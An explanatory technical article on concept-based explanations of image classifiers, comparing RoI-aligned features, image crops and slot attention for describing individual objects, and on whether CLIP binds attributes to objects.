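# Explaining image classifiers object by object: concepts, detected instances and region-of-interest features

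## Concepts, classifiers and detected objects

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "severe arthritis". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose internal numbers mean little to people. Concept-based explanation addresses this problem by accounting for a label through concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "striped", "red" or "wheel". Each concept gets a score for how strongly the model detects it in the picture. Most methods score a concept for the picture as a whole, but a smaller body of work ties each concept to one object, so that "red" describes a particular car. Usually, a separate model locates the object and puts a box around it.

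### Labelling an image and finding the objects in it

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) defines classification as deciding whether an object of a given category is present in an image. Some classifiers choose exactly one label, such as one bird species out of 200. Others are multi-label and may return "person", "dog" and "bicycle" for the same street photograph. Neither kind counts objects, so a picture of one dog and a picture of five dogs both get the label "dog".

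A detector also locates objects by returning a box around each one it finds, normally with a category and a confidence score, so an image of five dogs should yield five boxes. Each dog is an instance, which means an individual object as opposed to its category.

How much the difference between describing an image and describing an object in it matters depends on the pictures. COCO, the dataset that Lin and colleagues built, contains 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, in which paid workers outlined 2.5 million objects from 91 categories. It averages 7.7 instances per image, compared with 3.0 for ImageNet and 2.3 for PASCAL VOC, two older collections. In a close-up of a single bird, "there is red in this image" means nearly the same as "this bird is red", but in a COCO street scene, a claim about the image is often different from a claim about one object in it.

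### Concept bottleneck models

Many image networks first turn the image into a feature map, a coarse grid over the image with a list of numbers in each cell. Each position in the list is a channel, and a channel tends to respond to some visual pattern wherever it occurs. An ordinary classifier then condenses the grid into an embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole image, and computes the label from it.

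Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a layer of concepts in between. A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, has two parts:

label = g(h(x))

Here x is the image, h turns it into a list of K concept scores c₁, …, c_K, and g computes the label from those scores and nothing else. (The letters follow *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025). Readers who go to other papers should watch for this, since Koh and colleagues write f(g(x)), with g for the concepts.) In most recent models g is linear, which means that the score for a class y is a weighted sum:

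score(y) = b_y + w_y1·c₁ + … + w_yK·c_K

The model learns the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the class "fire engine" gives weight 2 to "red" and weight 3 to "ladder", and a photograph scores 0.9 on "red" and 0.5 on "ladder". Then "red" contributes 1.8 to the class score and "ladder" contributes 1.5. A user can read these contributions directly, and can also overwrite a concept score to see whether the label changes.

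Koh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. For bird photographs, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, with a linear layer on top. For knee x-rays, they used ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, but g was a small neural network, whose weights are harder to interpret. Their best bottleneck for birds misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and got about 3% of the attributes wrong. On the x-rays, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network. When they simulated an expert correcting some concept scores at test time, accuracy rose well above the standard model's. They caution that editing the "bone spur" score shows how the model uses that score and is not evidence of how bone spurs affect knees.

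In the bird experiment, the attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even a pale one. The concept labels therefore describe the species. In the x-ray experiment, they describe the individual knee.

### Where concept scores come from

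Koh and colleagues relied on human annotation, which is costly. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) write in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that concept lists still usually come either from human annotation or from a language model that generates likely properties from the class names alone. They consider both sources unsatisfactory and propose classifying from a written caption of the image instead.

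Many recent models score each word in the list using CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in a common space. The score for "striped" is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the word's vector, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts the average over the training images and divides by the standard deviation. The result measures resemblance, so a high value makes it likely that the image contains stripes, but the value is not a probability.

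A third approach is to discover concepts with an algorithm that looks for recurring patterns in a network's features. The patterns are named afterwards. Some methods give each pattern the word whose CLIP vector is closest to it. Others rely on people. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), a person must look at the images that activate each concept most and decide what they have in common. The paper acknowledges that this does not scale to large numbers of concepts.

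The linear g that makes a CBM easy to read can also make its concepts irrelevant. Tapli and colleagues point out that in several well-known models the last step of h is linear too. The two linear steps then combine into one, W_f·W_c = W, and the model behaves like an ordinary linear classifier on the image embedding, whatever its concepts are called. When they replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its concepts. They propose adding a non-linear step inside h, which prevents the two steps from combining but does not by itself guarantee that a concept's score measures what its name suggests.

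Concepts can also be used to explain a classifier built without a bottleneck. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of striped things, for example, and random pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The rate at which the "zebra" score changes along that direction measures how sensitive the network's answer is to "striped".

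### "Where" and "what"

A more familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image by how much they mattered for an output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used method of the same name for drawing these maps. The method uses the last feature map of a convolutional network, because that layer combines fairly abstract content with a rough record of position. Here, A^k is channel k of the feature map and y is the score to explain.

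1. Compute how much y would change with a small change in each cell of each channel (the gradient).
2. Average these values over all cells of a channel. This gives one weight per channel, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij, where Z is the number of cells.
3. Add up the channels with those weights and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

The last step keeps only the places that support the output. The map has the same resolution as the grid, which is 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "boxer" covers the dog and the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat.

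The cat's stripes, ears and outline all lie in the same warm patch of the map. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a coarse map leaves it unclear why the network calls this animal a tiger cat, so they combine it with a sharper, pixel-level method that brings out the stripes. Even a sharper map leaves viewers to interpret the highlighted region themselves, a problem Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) raise in *CE-FAM*. By contrast, a CBM's concept score, such as "striped, 0.9", names a property but doesn't show where it is in the image.

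Grad-CAM can also locate concepts, because it accepts any output that has a gradient. Kuroki and Yamasaki use a concept score instead of a class score, which produces a map for a concept such as "striped". But one highlighted region may cover several objects, such as two parked cars, and the usual checks would not detect this. In the pointing game, a test that Selvaraju and colleagues adapted, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside any annotated instance of the right category, so in a picture of five dogs, a point on any of them counts.

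### How a detector finds objects

Object detectors distinguish individual objects of the same class, such as two dogs in one image. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) describes detection as harder than classification because the model has to process many candidate locations and refine them, since they are only roughly right. Its solution, completed by *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), is a two-stage detector, which first proposes boxes and then examines them. Object-based concept models still take boxes from descendants of this design.

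1. A convolutional network, the backbone, turns the whole image into one feature map. With a cell for every 16 pixels, an image of 1000 by 600 pixels becomes a grid of roughly 60 by 40.
2. A small network slides over the grid and considers nine reference boxes at each cell, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 20,000 in total. For each it estimates whether the box holds any object at all, and how to shift and stretch the box for a better fit. The best become proposals.
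3. For each proposal, now a region of interest (RoI), the detector takes the part of the shared feature map that lies under the box and reduces it to a small grid of fixed size, such as 7 by 7, however large the box is. Girshick did this by keeping the highest value in each sub-window; a later operation, RoIAlign, samples the features without rounding the box's coordinates.
4. Further layers turn these features into a probability for every category plus "background", and into a refined box for every category.
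5. The detector deletes boxes that repeat one another.

Deletion requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With a 20-pixel shift, the IoU falls to 0.67.

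Non-maximum suppression uses this measure to reduce the number of boxes. It goes through them from the highest score to the lowest and drops any box whose IoU with a box it has already kept exceeds a threshold. Ren and colleagues apply it to the proposals with a threshold of 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 proposals per image. This threshold would remove one box from the first pair above and keep both boxes in the second. Girshick runs it again on the final detections, separately for each category, so a "car" box never removes a "van" box, even if both are on the same vehicle.

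An ordinary detector outputs a short list of boxes with categories and scores. It has no output for "red", so a concept model has to compute that from some description of each object, such as the aligned features under the box or a crop of the picture. Models that learn slots, a fixed set of vectors that compete to represent parts of the image, do not use boxes.

### A red car and a blue van

In a hypothetical test case, image P shows a red car and a blue van, and image Q shows a blue car and a red van. The test is to decide whether each image contains a red car, and only P does. Both images contain something red, something blue, a car and a van, so they differ only in which colour goes with which vehicle. Researchers use the term "binding" for representing this pairing.

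Requests such as "red car" are common in current detection work. The training data for *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), a model for locating objects, include both category names and referring expressions, which are phrases that identify one instance by its attributes, state, actions or relations to other things. A detector trained on such phrases could return a box for "red car" directly, but the box alone would not show how much "red" and "car" each contributed to the detection.

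Suppose now that an image classifier outputs "yes, there is a red car" for P, and we want to explain this label, which applies to the whole image. A good explanation through objects would give the box around the car, the box's scores for "red" and "car", and how much those scores added to the "yes". *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* is about explanations of this kind.

Suppose instead that a detector has drawn a box around the same vehicle and marked it "car" with a confidence of 0.93. An explanation would then address why the box got that category and score, without involving the image label. It might point to the wheels, or to the road outside the box. Explaining detections is a field of its own, with surveys such as *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), and much of it consists of heat-map methods adapted to start from one box's score.

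The answers to these two questions are easy to confuse. The detector may have recognised the car by its wheels, while the classifier's "yes" depends on the word "car" from one box and the word "red" from a reflection on the van. An explanation of the image label usually takes the boxes as given and does not explain why the detector drew them. One can check an explanation of the image label by setting the car's "red" score to zero and seeing whether the answer is still "yes", but checking an explanation of the detected box requires changing the pixels and running the detector again.

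## Three ways to describe one object: aligned features, crops and slots

To score "red" for one car, a model needs a list of numbers that describes that car and not the whole street. There are three common ways to produce this list. The model can compute a feature map of the whole image and read off the part under the car's box (RoI-aligned features). It can crop the image to the box and run an encoder on the crop alone (crop encoding). Or it can divide the image among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, without using boxes. The choice affects which pixels can influence the "red" score and how much detail of a small object is kept.

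### RoIPool and RoIAlign

A detector gives the corners of a box in pixels, but each cell of a feature map covers many pixels. The stride is the number of pixels per cell along each axis. With a stride of 16, pixel position x lies at x/16 on the map, which is usually not a whole number.

Girshick's pooling operation, now known as RoIPool, deals with this by rounding twice, as He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mask R-CNN*. It rounds the edges of the box to whole cells, divides the rounded box into a grid of bins, rounds the edges of the bins, and then takes the highest value in each bin.

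He and colleagues proposed RoIAlign as a replacement that never rounds:

1. Divide the box's coordinates by the stride and keep the fractions.
2. Divide the box into equal bins and keep those fractions too.
3. Place a few regularly spaced sample points in each bin. He and colleagues use four.
4. Compute the value at each point by bilinear interpolation, which is a weighted average of the four surrounding cells in which nearer cells count for more.
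5. Take the average or the maximum of the samples in each bin.

If a point lies a fraction a of the way from column i to column i+1, and a fraction b of the way from row j to row j+1, its value in a feature map F is:

value = (1−a)(1−b)·F(i, j) + a(1−b)·F(i+1, j) + (1−a)b·F(i, j+1) + ab·F(i+1, j+1)

At a stride of 16, a box that runs from x = 100 to x = 260 pixels spans 6.25 to 16.25 cells, a width of exactly 10 cells. If the width is divided into seven bins, each is 10/7 ≈ 1.43 cells wide, so the centre of the first bin lies at 6.25 + 0.714 = 6.964. With one sample per bin, the sampled value is 0.036 of cell 6 plus 0.964 of cell 7. This calculation places cell 6 at position 6. Some software places it at 6.5, which changes the weights but not the principle. With four samples per bin, there are two horizontal positions, 6.607 and 7.321, and averaging them gives weights of about 0.20, 0.64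 and 0.16 to cells 6, 7 and 8.

Rounding the box first moves its edges to 6 and 16 (96 and 256 pixels), which shifts the whole box 4 pixels to the left. The centre of the first bin moves to 6.714, and the weights become 0.286 for cell 6 and 0.714 for cell 7. The second rounding, of the bin edges, adds further distortion. The bins are 1.43 cells wide, so their edges cannot all be whole numbers. If the software rounds each edge to the nearest cell, the seven bins alternate between one and two cells wide.

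A shift of 4 pixels hardly matters for a car that is 160 pixels wide, but shifts matter more for small objects. A box from 103 to 135 pixels spans 6.44 to 8.44 cells, and rounding moves it to 6 and 8, or 96 and 128 pixels. The object is 32 pixels wide and the box has shifted by 7, so more than a fifth of the rounded box now covers something else. Rounding can shift an edge by at most half a cell, which is 8 pixels at a stride of 16 and 16 pixels at a stride of 32.

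Kaiming He and colleagues measured the effect on COCO in 2017 with a detector that also outlines each object. They used average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms and, in COCO's version, locates them more closely. At a stride of 16, outline AP was 26.9 with RoIPool and 30.3 with RoIAlign. RoIWarp, which interpolates between cells but still rounds the box, reached only about 27, so the gain came from leaving out the rounding and not from the interpolation. At a stride of 32, RoIAlign raised outline AP by 7.3 points and box AP from 28.2 to 34.0. With a backbone that also provides finer feature maps, the gains shrank to 1.5 points for outlines and 0.5 for boxes.

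These results are about location, and He and colleagues expected rounding to matter less for classification, which tolerates small shifts. Scoring a concept such as "red" is closer to classification than to drawing an outline, so a concept model probably gains little from RoIAlign on large objects and more on small ones or on small parts such as a wheel. Most software has long used RoIAlign anyway, with minor differences between implementations. *Scene Understanding for Autonomous Manipulation with Deep Learning* (2019), for example, describes the version that takes the maximum of the four samples, and He and colleagues found almost no difference between taking the maximum and taking the average.

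RoIAlign outputs a small grid with a list of channel values in each cell. A concept model can average the cells into one vector, which is simple but discards the object's layout, or pass the grid through further layers. Neither option restores detail missing from the feature map. The 32-pixel object above is two feature-map cells wide, so its seven columns of samples all come from the same four columns of the map.

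The box also limits where the model reads features, but not which pixels influenced them. Girshick notes that the image area affecting one region's features often spans the entire picture.

### Crop encoding

Crop encoding works on the picture itself:

1. Cut out the pixels inside the box.
2. Resize the cut-out to the encoder's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Run the encoder on it as if it were a complete photograph.
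4. Use the resulting embedding as the description of the object.

Cropping is convenient with CLIP, which can compare a crop of a car with the word "red" just as it compares a whole image, without any training on regions. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* describes its objects this way.

Most boxes are not square, so their crops have to be stretched or padded to fit a square input. Stretching changes the object's proportions, which could affect concepts such as "round" or "long". Padding keeps the proportions but fills part of the input with blank pixels. *CLIPSelf* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pads its crops, while *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a simplified version of the same method that enlarges them to fill the input.

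The original objection to crops was that they were slow to process. R-CNN, the predecessor of Fast R-CNN, ran a convolutional network separately on every proposed box, and Girshick reports that this took 47 seconds per image on a graphics processor of the time. Sharing one feature map among all boxes cut this to 0.3 seconds, excluding the time to propose the boxes. But these detectors have to examine about 2,000 proposals per image, whereas a concept model needs to describe only the objects the detector keeps, perhaps eight in a typical COCO image.

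For so few objects, encoding crops may not take more computation than encoding the whole image. Many CLIP encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an input of 224 by 224 gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A whole image of 640 by 640 gives 1,600 tokens, about as many as eight crops of that size. An image of 1024 by 1024 gives 4,096, about as many as 21 crops, and the computation needed to compare tokens with one another grows faster than the number of tokens. One pass over a large image takes less computation than separate crops only when there are many objects.

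Enlarging a crop of a small object spreads the object over more patches but adds no detail. At 224 by 224, the 32-pixel object fills all 196 patches, but each patch covers only about 2.3 by 2.3 of the original pixels. Stripes too fine for the camera to record are still missing, and the encoder receives a blurred picture unlike most of the photographs it was trained on. A crop can still retain more detail than a shared feature map. Shrinking a photograph from 640 to 224 pixels wide before encoding it leaves the same object 11 pixels wide, which is less than one patch.

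A crop also removes the surroundings, so it loses clues such as a football pitch that makes an orange disc easier to identify as a ball. This loss can be an advantage for an explanation, because a "red" score computed from a crop cannot come from a red van elsewhere in the picture unless part of the van lies inside the box.

### Slot attention

Aligned features and crops both need boxes, and therefore a detector trained on labelled objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that needs neither. The method turns a feature map with N cells into K slots, where K is set in advance. Each slot is a vector that should end up describing one object or the background.

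Each slot starts as a random vector. The method then repeats a short procedure (three times in Locatello and colleagues' experiments). In the formulas below, x_i is the feature vector of cell i and s_j is slot j. The functions k, q and v are learned linear maps to vectors of length D.

1. Measure how well each cell matches each slot: M_ij = k(x_i)·q(s_j) / √D.
2. Turn the matches of each cell into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where l runs over the slots.
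3. For each slot, average the cells, weighted by these shares: u_j = Σ_i a_ij·v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij.
4. Update each slot from its old value and u_j with a small learned network, which is the same for all slots.

Researchers say that slots compete because the second step applies a softmax across slots. Suppose a cell on the red car matches three slots with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first slot gets a share of about 0.79, and the others get about 0.11 each. If the second slot's score rises to 2, the first slot's share falls to 0.47, although its own score has not changed. Ordinary attention normalises across the cells instead, so every slot could have most of its weight on the car, with no slot covering the van. With a softmax across slots, each cell's shares add up to 1, so every part of the image must go to some slot.

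The procedure resembles k-means clustering, in which each point joins the nearest centre and each centre then moves to the average of its points. The slots must start at random values because identical slots would receive identical shares and stay identical. The random start also makes the slot order arbitrary. The car may be in slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next, so an explanation cannot give a slot a permanent name.

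Slots can be learned without boxes or categories. In the unsupervised version, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask marking where that picture applies. The model combines the pictures according to their masks and learns by reducing the difference between the result and the original image. Each slot has limited capacity, which is meant to make it easier for a slot to describe one coherent object than scattered pieces of several.

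Locatello and colleagues also trained a version with labels, which is closer to what a concept model needs. A small classifier predicts an object's properties from each slot. Because neither the slots nor the labels have a fixed order, an algorithm finds the pairing that fits best. Training requires a list of the objects' properties for each image but no boxes or outlines, and the attention still came to pick out individual objects.

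Locatello and colleagues tested whether the slots in the unsupervised version grouped pixels by object. They used the adjusted Rand index, where 100 means perfect agreement with the true grouping and 0 means agreement by chance. The model scored 98.8 on computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids and 91.3 on images of overlapping flat shapes. A comparison model that replaced slot attention with an ordinary neural network scored about 60 on both. These scores ignore background pixels, and all the images were synthetic, with clean surfaces and few kinds of object.

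Photographs are harder for slot models. *QASA* (2026) traces the main changes since then, including DINOSAUR, which works better on real images because it reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still see two weaknesses: slots rely too much on low-level features and carry too little high-level meaning, and the encoder has to stay fixed during training because reconstruction needs a stable target.

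*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes the finished slots as a disentangled summary of the scene. That is the aim, but the four steps do not guarantee one slot per object, and a slot may hold half a car or two cars together. Slots are also harder to link to words than crops are. A slot does not lie in CLIP's common space unless trained to, so a model normally needs an extra trained layer to map a slot to a word such as "red".

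### Testing aligned features against crops

With CLIP, aligned features and crops can be compared directly. Both methods take the same hand-drawn boxes, produce a vector for each box, and choose the category whose name has the most similar vector. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) explains that using correct boxes keeps naming errors separate from locating errors. The usual measure is top-1 mean accuracy, which is the percentage of boxes in each category whose first-choice name is correct, averaged across categories.

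A CLIP vision transformer (ViT) needs a small modification to produce a feature map. It has patch tokens and a class token, whose final value serves as the embedding of the whole image. Self-attention mixes information among all the tokens in each layer. Wu and colleagues leave out the self-attention in the last layer, drop the class token and arrange the remaining tokens in a grid, which RoIAlign can sample like any other feature map.

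On COCO boxes, with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, Wu and colleagues measured 63.8% accuracy for crops and 29.3% for aligned features. Crops were also more accurate with the larger ViT-L/14, at every image size they tried. In CLIP models built on convolutional networks, aligned features were more accurate than crops once the input was larger than 640 by 640 pixels. The weakness of aligned features is therefore specific to transformers and is not caused by RoIAlign.

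*Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the way CLIP learns. Training compares only the class token with the caption, so nothing pushes the final patch tokens on a car to match the word "car". A retrieval test by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared the feature at each location in the map with 50 embeddings of whole images and, separately, with 50 embeddings of cropped regions. With ViT-B/16, the best match was the feature's own image 67.0% of the time, but its own region only 34.7% of the time.

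Wu and colleagues propose a remedy, CLIPSelf, which trains aligned features to match crop features. It uses two copies of the same encoder, a fixed "teacher" that encodes crops and a "student" that encodes the whole image and is trained.

1. Divide a training image into a grid of m by n rectangles, with m and n chosen at random from 1 to 6.
2. Encode each rectangle as a crop with the teacher, which gives a vector t_ij.
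3. Encode the whole image with the student and use RoIAlign to get a vector s_ij for the same rectangle.
4. Adjust the student to reduce the average of 1 − cos(s_ij, t_ij) over all rectangles.

The training needs no labels or captions. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, it raised the accuracy of aligned features from 29.3% to 67.4%, slightly above the 63.8% for crops. The table below gives the results for this encoder and three others. EVA-CLIP is a family of CLIP models trained with a revised method.

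| Encoder | Aligned features, original model | Aligned features after CLIPSelf |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 29.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 21.4% | 68.9% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 | 18.2% | 72.1% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.7% | 77.1% |

The student's narrow win over crops does not prove that aligned features are better in principle. The student was trained on COCO photographs and processed them at 1024 by 1024 pixels, while each crop entered the unmodified encoder at 224 by 224. Resolution clearly matters, since training the EVA-CLIP version of ViT-B/16 at 320 by 320 gave 46.5%, compared with 72.1% at 1024 by 1024. But resolution alone does not explain the 72.1%, because training the same model at 1024 by 1024 on ordinary image captions gave only about 52%.

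The choice of training regions also matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced the random grid with boxes proposed by a detector, accuracy on COCO's boxes rose from 72.1% to 74.0%, but accuracy on background areas such as sky and grass fell from 46.8% to 36.8%. The change would therefore help a model recognize "car" but make it worse at recognizing "grassy". Zhao and colleagues add that most methods of this type damage CLIP's performance on whole images. A model that scores some concepts per object and others for the scene may therefore need to keep the original encoder for the scene.

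Later work has mostly kept the idea and changed the details. *Locality Alignment* reports that its copy of CLIPSelf performed poorly, and attributes this to making the student reproduce the crop's class token from an average of its own patches. *FarSLIP* (2025), which adapts CLIP to satellite and aerial images, provides some support for this explanation. It got better results by matching aligned features to the average of the crop's patch tokens than to the crop's class token. *FarSLIP* also trained regions directly on category names, which improved segmentation with 16-pixel patches but slightly worsened it with 32-pixel patches. The paper suggests that the larger patches were too coarse for the small regions in its data.

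Cropping features instead of images can also make training faster. In *Unbiased Region-Language Alignment for Open-Vocabulary Dense Prediction* (2024), one pass through the training data took 37 minutes with image crops and 23 minutes with regions taken from the feature map, using the same pair of encoders. The two runs also used different training methods, so the cropping may not account for the whole difference.

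Several successors report higher accuracy. *DeCLIP* (2025) raised top-1 accuracy on COCO regions from 39.0% to 74.3%. Zhao and colleagues report that their method surpasses earlier ones at detecting and segmenting objects of any category named in words. Their method takes phrases such as "black car" from captions and uses a heat map for each phrase to decide which patches belong to it, so it needs no crops. Unmodified models start at between 18.2% and 56.7%, depending on the encoder, so comparing gains between papers is unsafe.

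Full detectors built on these encoders have improved too. *Refining CLIP's Spatial Awareness* (2025) tests them on COCO categories the detector was not trained on. With ViT-B/16, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 37.6 for CLIPSelf and 40.9 for the refined method. *Reconstructing CLIP for Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further gain of 4.5 points over *DeCLIP* on the same kind of test.

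Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for building the feature map by processing each patch separately, rather than first mixing in other patches. They assume that the crop's embedding is a linear function of the region's own features plus a small error. Mixing in an unrelated patch with weight S then increases the expected error by S² times the average squared length of that patch's projected vector. However, the argument treats the other patches as pure noise, and a patch of road may well help to identify a car. The design also does not keep patches fully separate, because it takes its features from the last three layers of the transformer, after earlier layers have already mixed information across the image.

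All these figures are limited as evidence for concept models because they measure how well a vector matches a category name such as "car", and an encoder could do well on that while confusing "red" with "blue". The averages also combine small and large objects, so they do not show which method is better for a distant car. They do show that an unmodified CLIP transformer is a poor source of RoI-aligned features, so anyone using one should either encode crops or first fine-tune the model on regions.

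### When objects overlap

Suppose the blue van is parked partly in front of the red car. The car's box then contains some of the van. A crop of the box shows both vehicles, and nothing in the input marks which one the encoder should describe. RoIAlign has the same problem, because its bins cover the whole box.

One solution is to average only the cells inside the object's outline, if the detector provides one. Wu and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The original model's accuracy was 33.5% with outlines and 29.3% with boxes. After CLIPSelf, it was 69.4% with outlines and 67.4% with boxes. The gain is small, but most boxes in an average photograph do not overlap much, so the gain could be larger in crowded scenes.

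Slots divide the cells themselves, so they can follow the boundary between the van and the car. Whether they do depends on how much the encoder's features differ between the two vehicles. Two red cars side by side are harder to separate than a red car and a blue van.

| | RoI-aligned features | Crops | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One encoder pass per image, which is expensive at high resolution; each extra box adds little | One encoder pass per object | One encoder pass per image and a few rounds of attention, after dedicated training |
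| Small objects | Cover only a few cells unless the input image is large | Fill the encoder's input, but enlargement adds no detail | Cover only a few cells and may share a slot with something else |
| Surroundings | Influence the features to an extent that depends on the encoder | Absent, except for what lies inside the box | Can influence the features before the slots form |
| Need for boxes | Yes | Yes | No, but the number of slots must be set |
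| Overlapping objects | Mixed where boxes overlap; averaging inside an outline helps somewhat | Both objects appear in the crop | Can be separated along their boundary, but similar objects may merge |

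## What a whole-image list of concepts leaves out

Scoring concepts for every object takes more work than scoring them once for the image. The main argument for doing it concerns binding. Applied to the earlier images P (a red car and a blue van) and Q (a blue car and a red van), it runs as follows:

1. A whole-image explanation consists of one score per concept.
2. P and Q contain the same concepts: "red", "blue", "car" and "van".
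3. The same scores therefore explain both images, although only P contains a red car.

If every score is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent), the label predictor g receives the input (1, 1, 1, 1) for both images, so it returns the same label for both, however complicated g is.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F records which features, such as "red" or "car", occur anywhere in a scene. The object code O records which combinations, such as "red car", occur. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round. If a scene may contain any number of vehicles, with two possible colours and two possible kinds, seven object codes share the feature code of P and Q. Only two of the seven describe scenes with one car and one van.

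Each step of the argument can be challenged, because real concept models do not fit it perfectly. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* supports the first step, reporting that CBMs typically derive their concepts from a single encoding of the entire image. But some methods, such as Kuroki and Yamasaki's, also draw a heat map for each concept. If the maps for "red" and "car" highlight the same vehicle, a viewer can pair the two. In a CBM, however, g receives only the scores, so the pairing would come from the viewer and would have played no part in the label.

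### Adding "red car" to the vocabulary

P and Q contain the same concepts only if the vocabulary lacks joint concepts such as "red car". Adding joint concepts solves the problem in principle but makes the vocabulary much larger. Covering 20 colours and 50 categories requires 70 separate concepts or 20 × 50 = 1,000 joint ones. Adding 10 materials raises these totals to 80 and 10,000.

A model built for one fixed task does not need every combination. If its only label is "contains a red car", one joint concept is enough. The growth in the number of combinations is mainly a problem when nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

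The same problem can arise between joint concepts. If "red car" and "damaged car" both score highly in a photograph of two cars, the scores do not show whether the red car is the damaged one. Settling this requires a third concept, "damaged red car".

A joint concept such as "red car" is also useful only if the model can score it correctly from the whole image. Many recent concept models would score it by comparing CLIP's embedding of the image with its embedding of the words "red car", and researchers have tested whether such comparisons work.

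### Binding in CLIP

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2022) tested CLIP on rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, with five labels to choose from. When each image showed one object, CLIP chose the right label 92.4% of the time on a set of eight colour-shape combinations. On the same eight combinations, accuracy fell to 31.4% when each image showed two objects that differed in both shape and colour. The wrong labels for these two-object images always included the swapped combinations. For example, if an image showed a red cube and a yellow sphere and the right label was "red cube", the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube".

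Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. A model that recognised every colour and shape but could not pair them would rule out two of the five labels and guess among the other three, which gives 33%, close to CLIP's result. CLIP's accuracy was lower on the other combinations, at 27.0% on a set of 14 and 7.2% on a set of two.

Lewis and colleagues then trained CLIP further on the set of 14. Accuracy rose to 86.9% on those combinations but fell to 0.25%, far below random guessing, on the eight left out of training. The swapped labels were often combinations from the training data, which probably explains why the model chose them. If this result carries over to photographs, training a model on some joint concepts could make it worse at others, though Lewis and colleagues suspect that more realistic images could give different results.

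CLIP's image embedding might not encode which attributes belong to which object, or it might encode this in a form that the comparison with text misses. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They first had CLIP choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, a test on which guessing would score 50%. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered solids, and 50% and 51% of the time on two sets of rendered animals.

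They then left out the text and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the image embedding as input. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on. The test images showed combinations absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy was between 95% and 99% on the three datasets.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with random baselines of 12% or 25%. A stricter baseline is 50%, because a probe that detects both colours in a two-object scene has an even chance of picking the right one. As a control, they trained an encoder to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about which attributes belong to which object, at least for two objects. Accuracy fell from about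 90% to around 60% as the number of objects grew.

Another of their experiments is a larger version of P and Q. Each image shows many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contain one red sphere. The red sphere adds nothing to the list of concepts, since "red" and "sphere" are already on it. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings still detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Comparing the images with captions did no better than chance.

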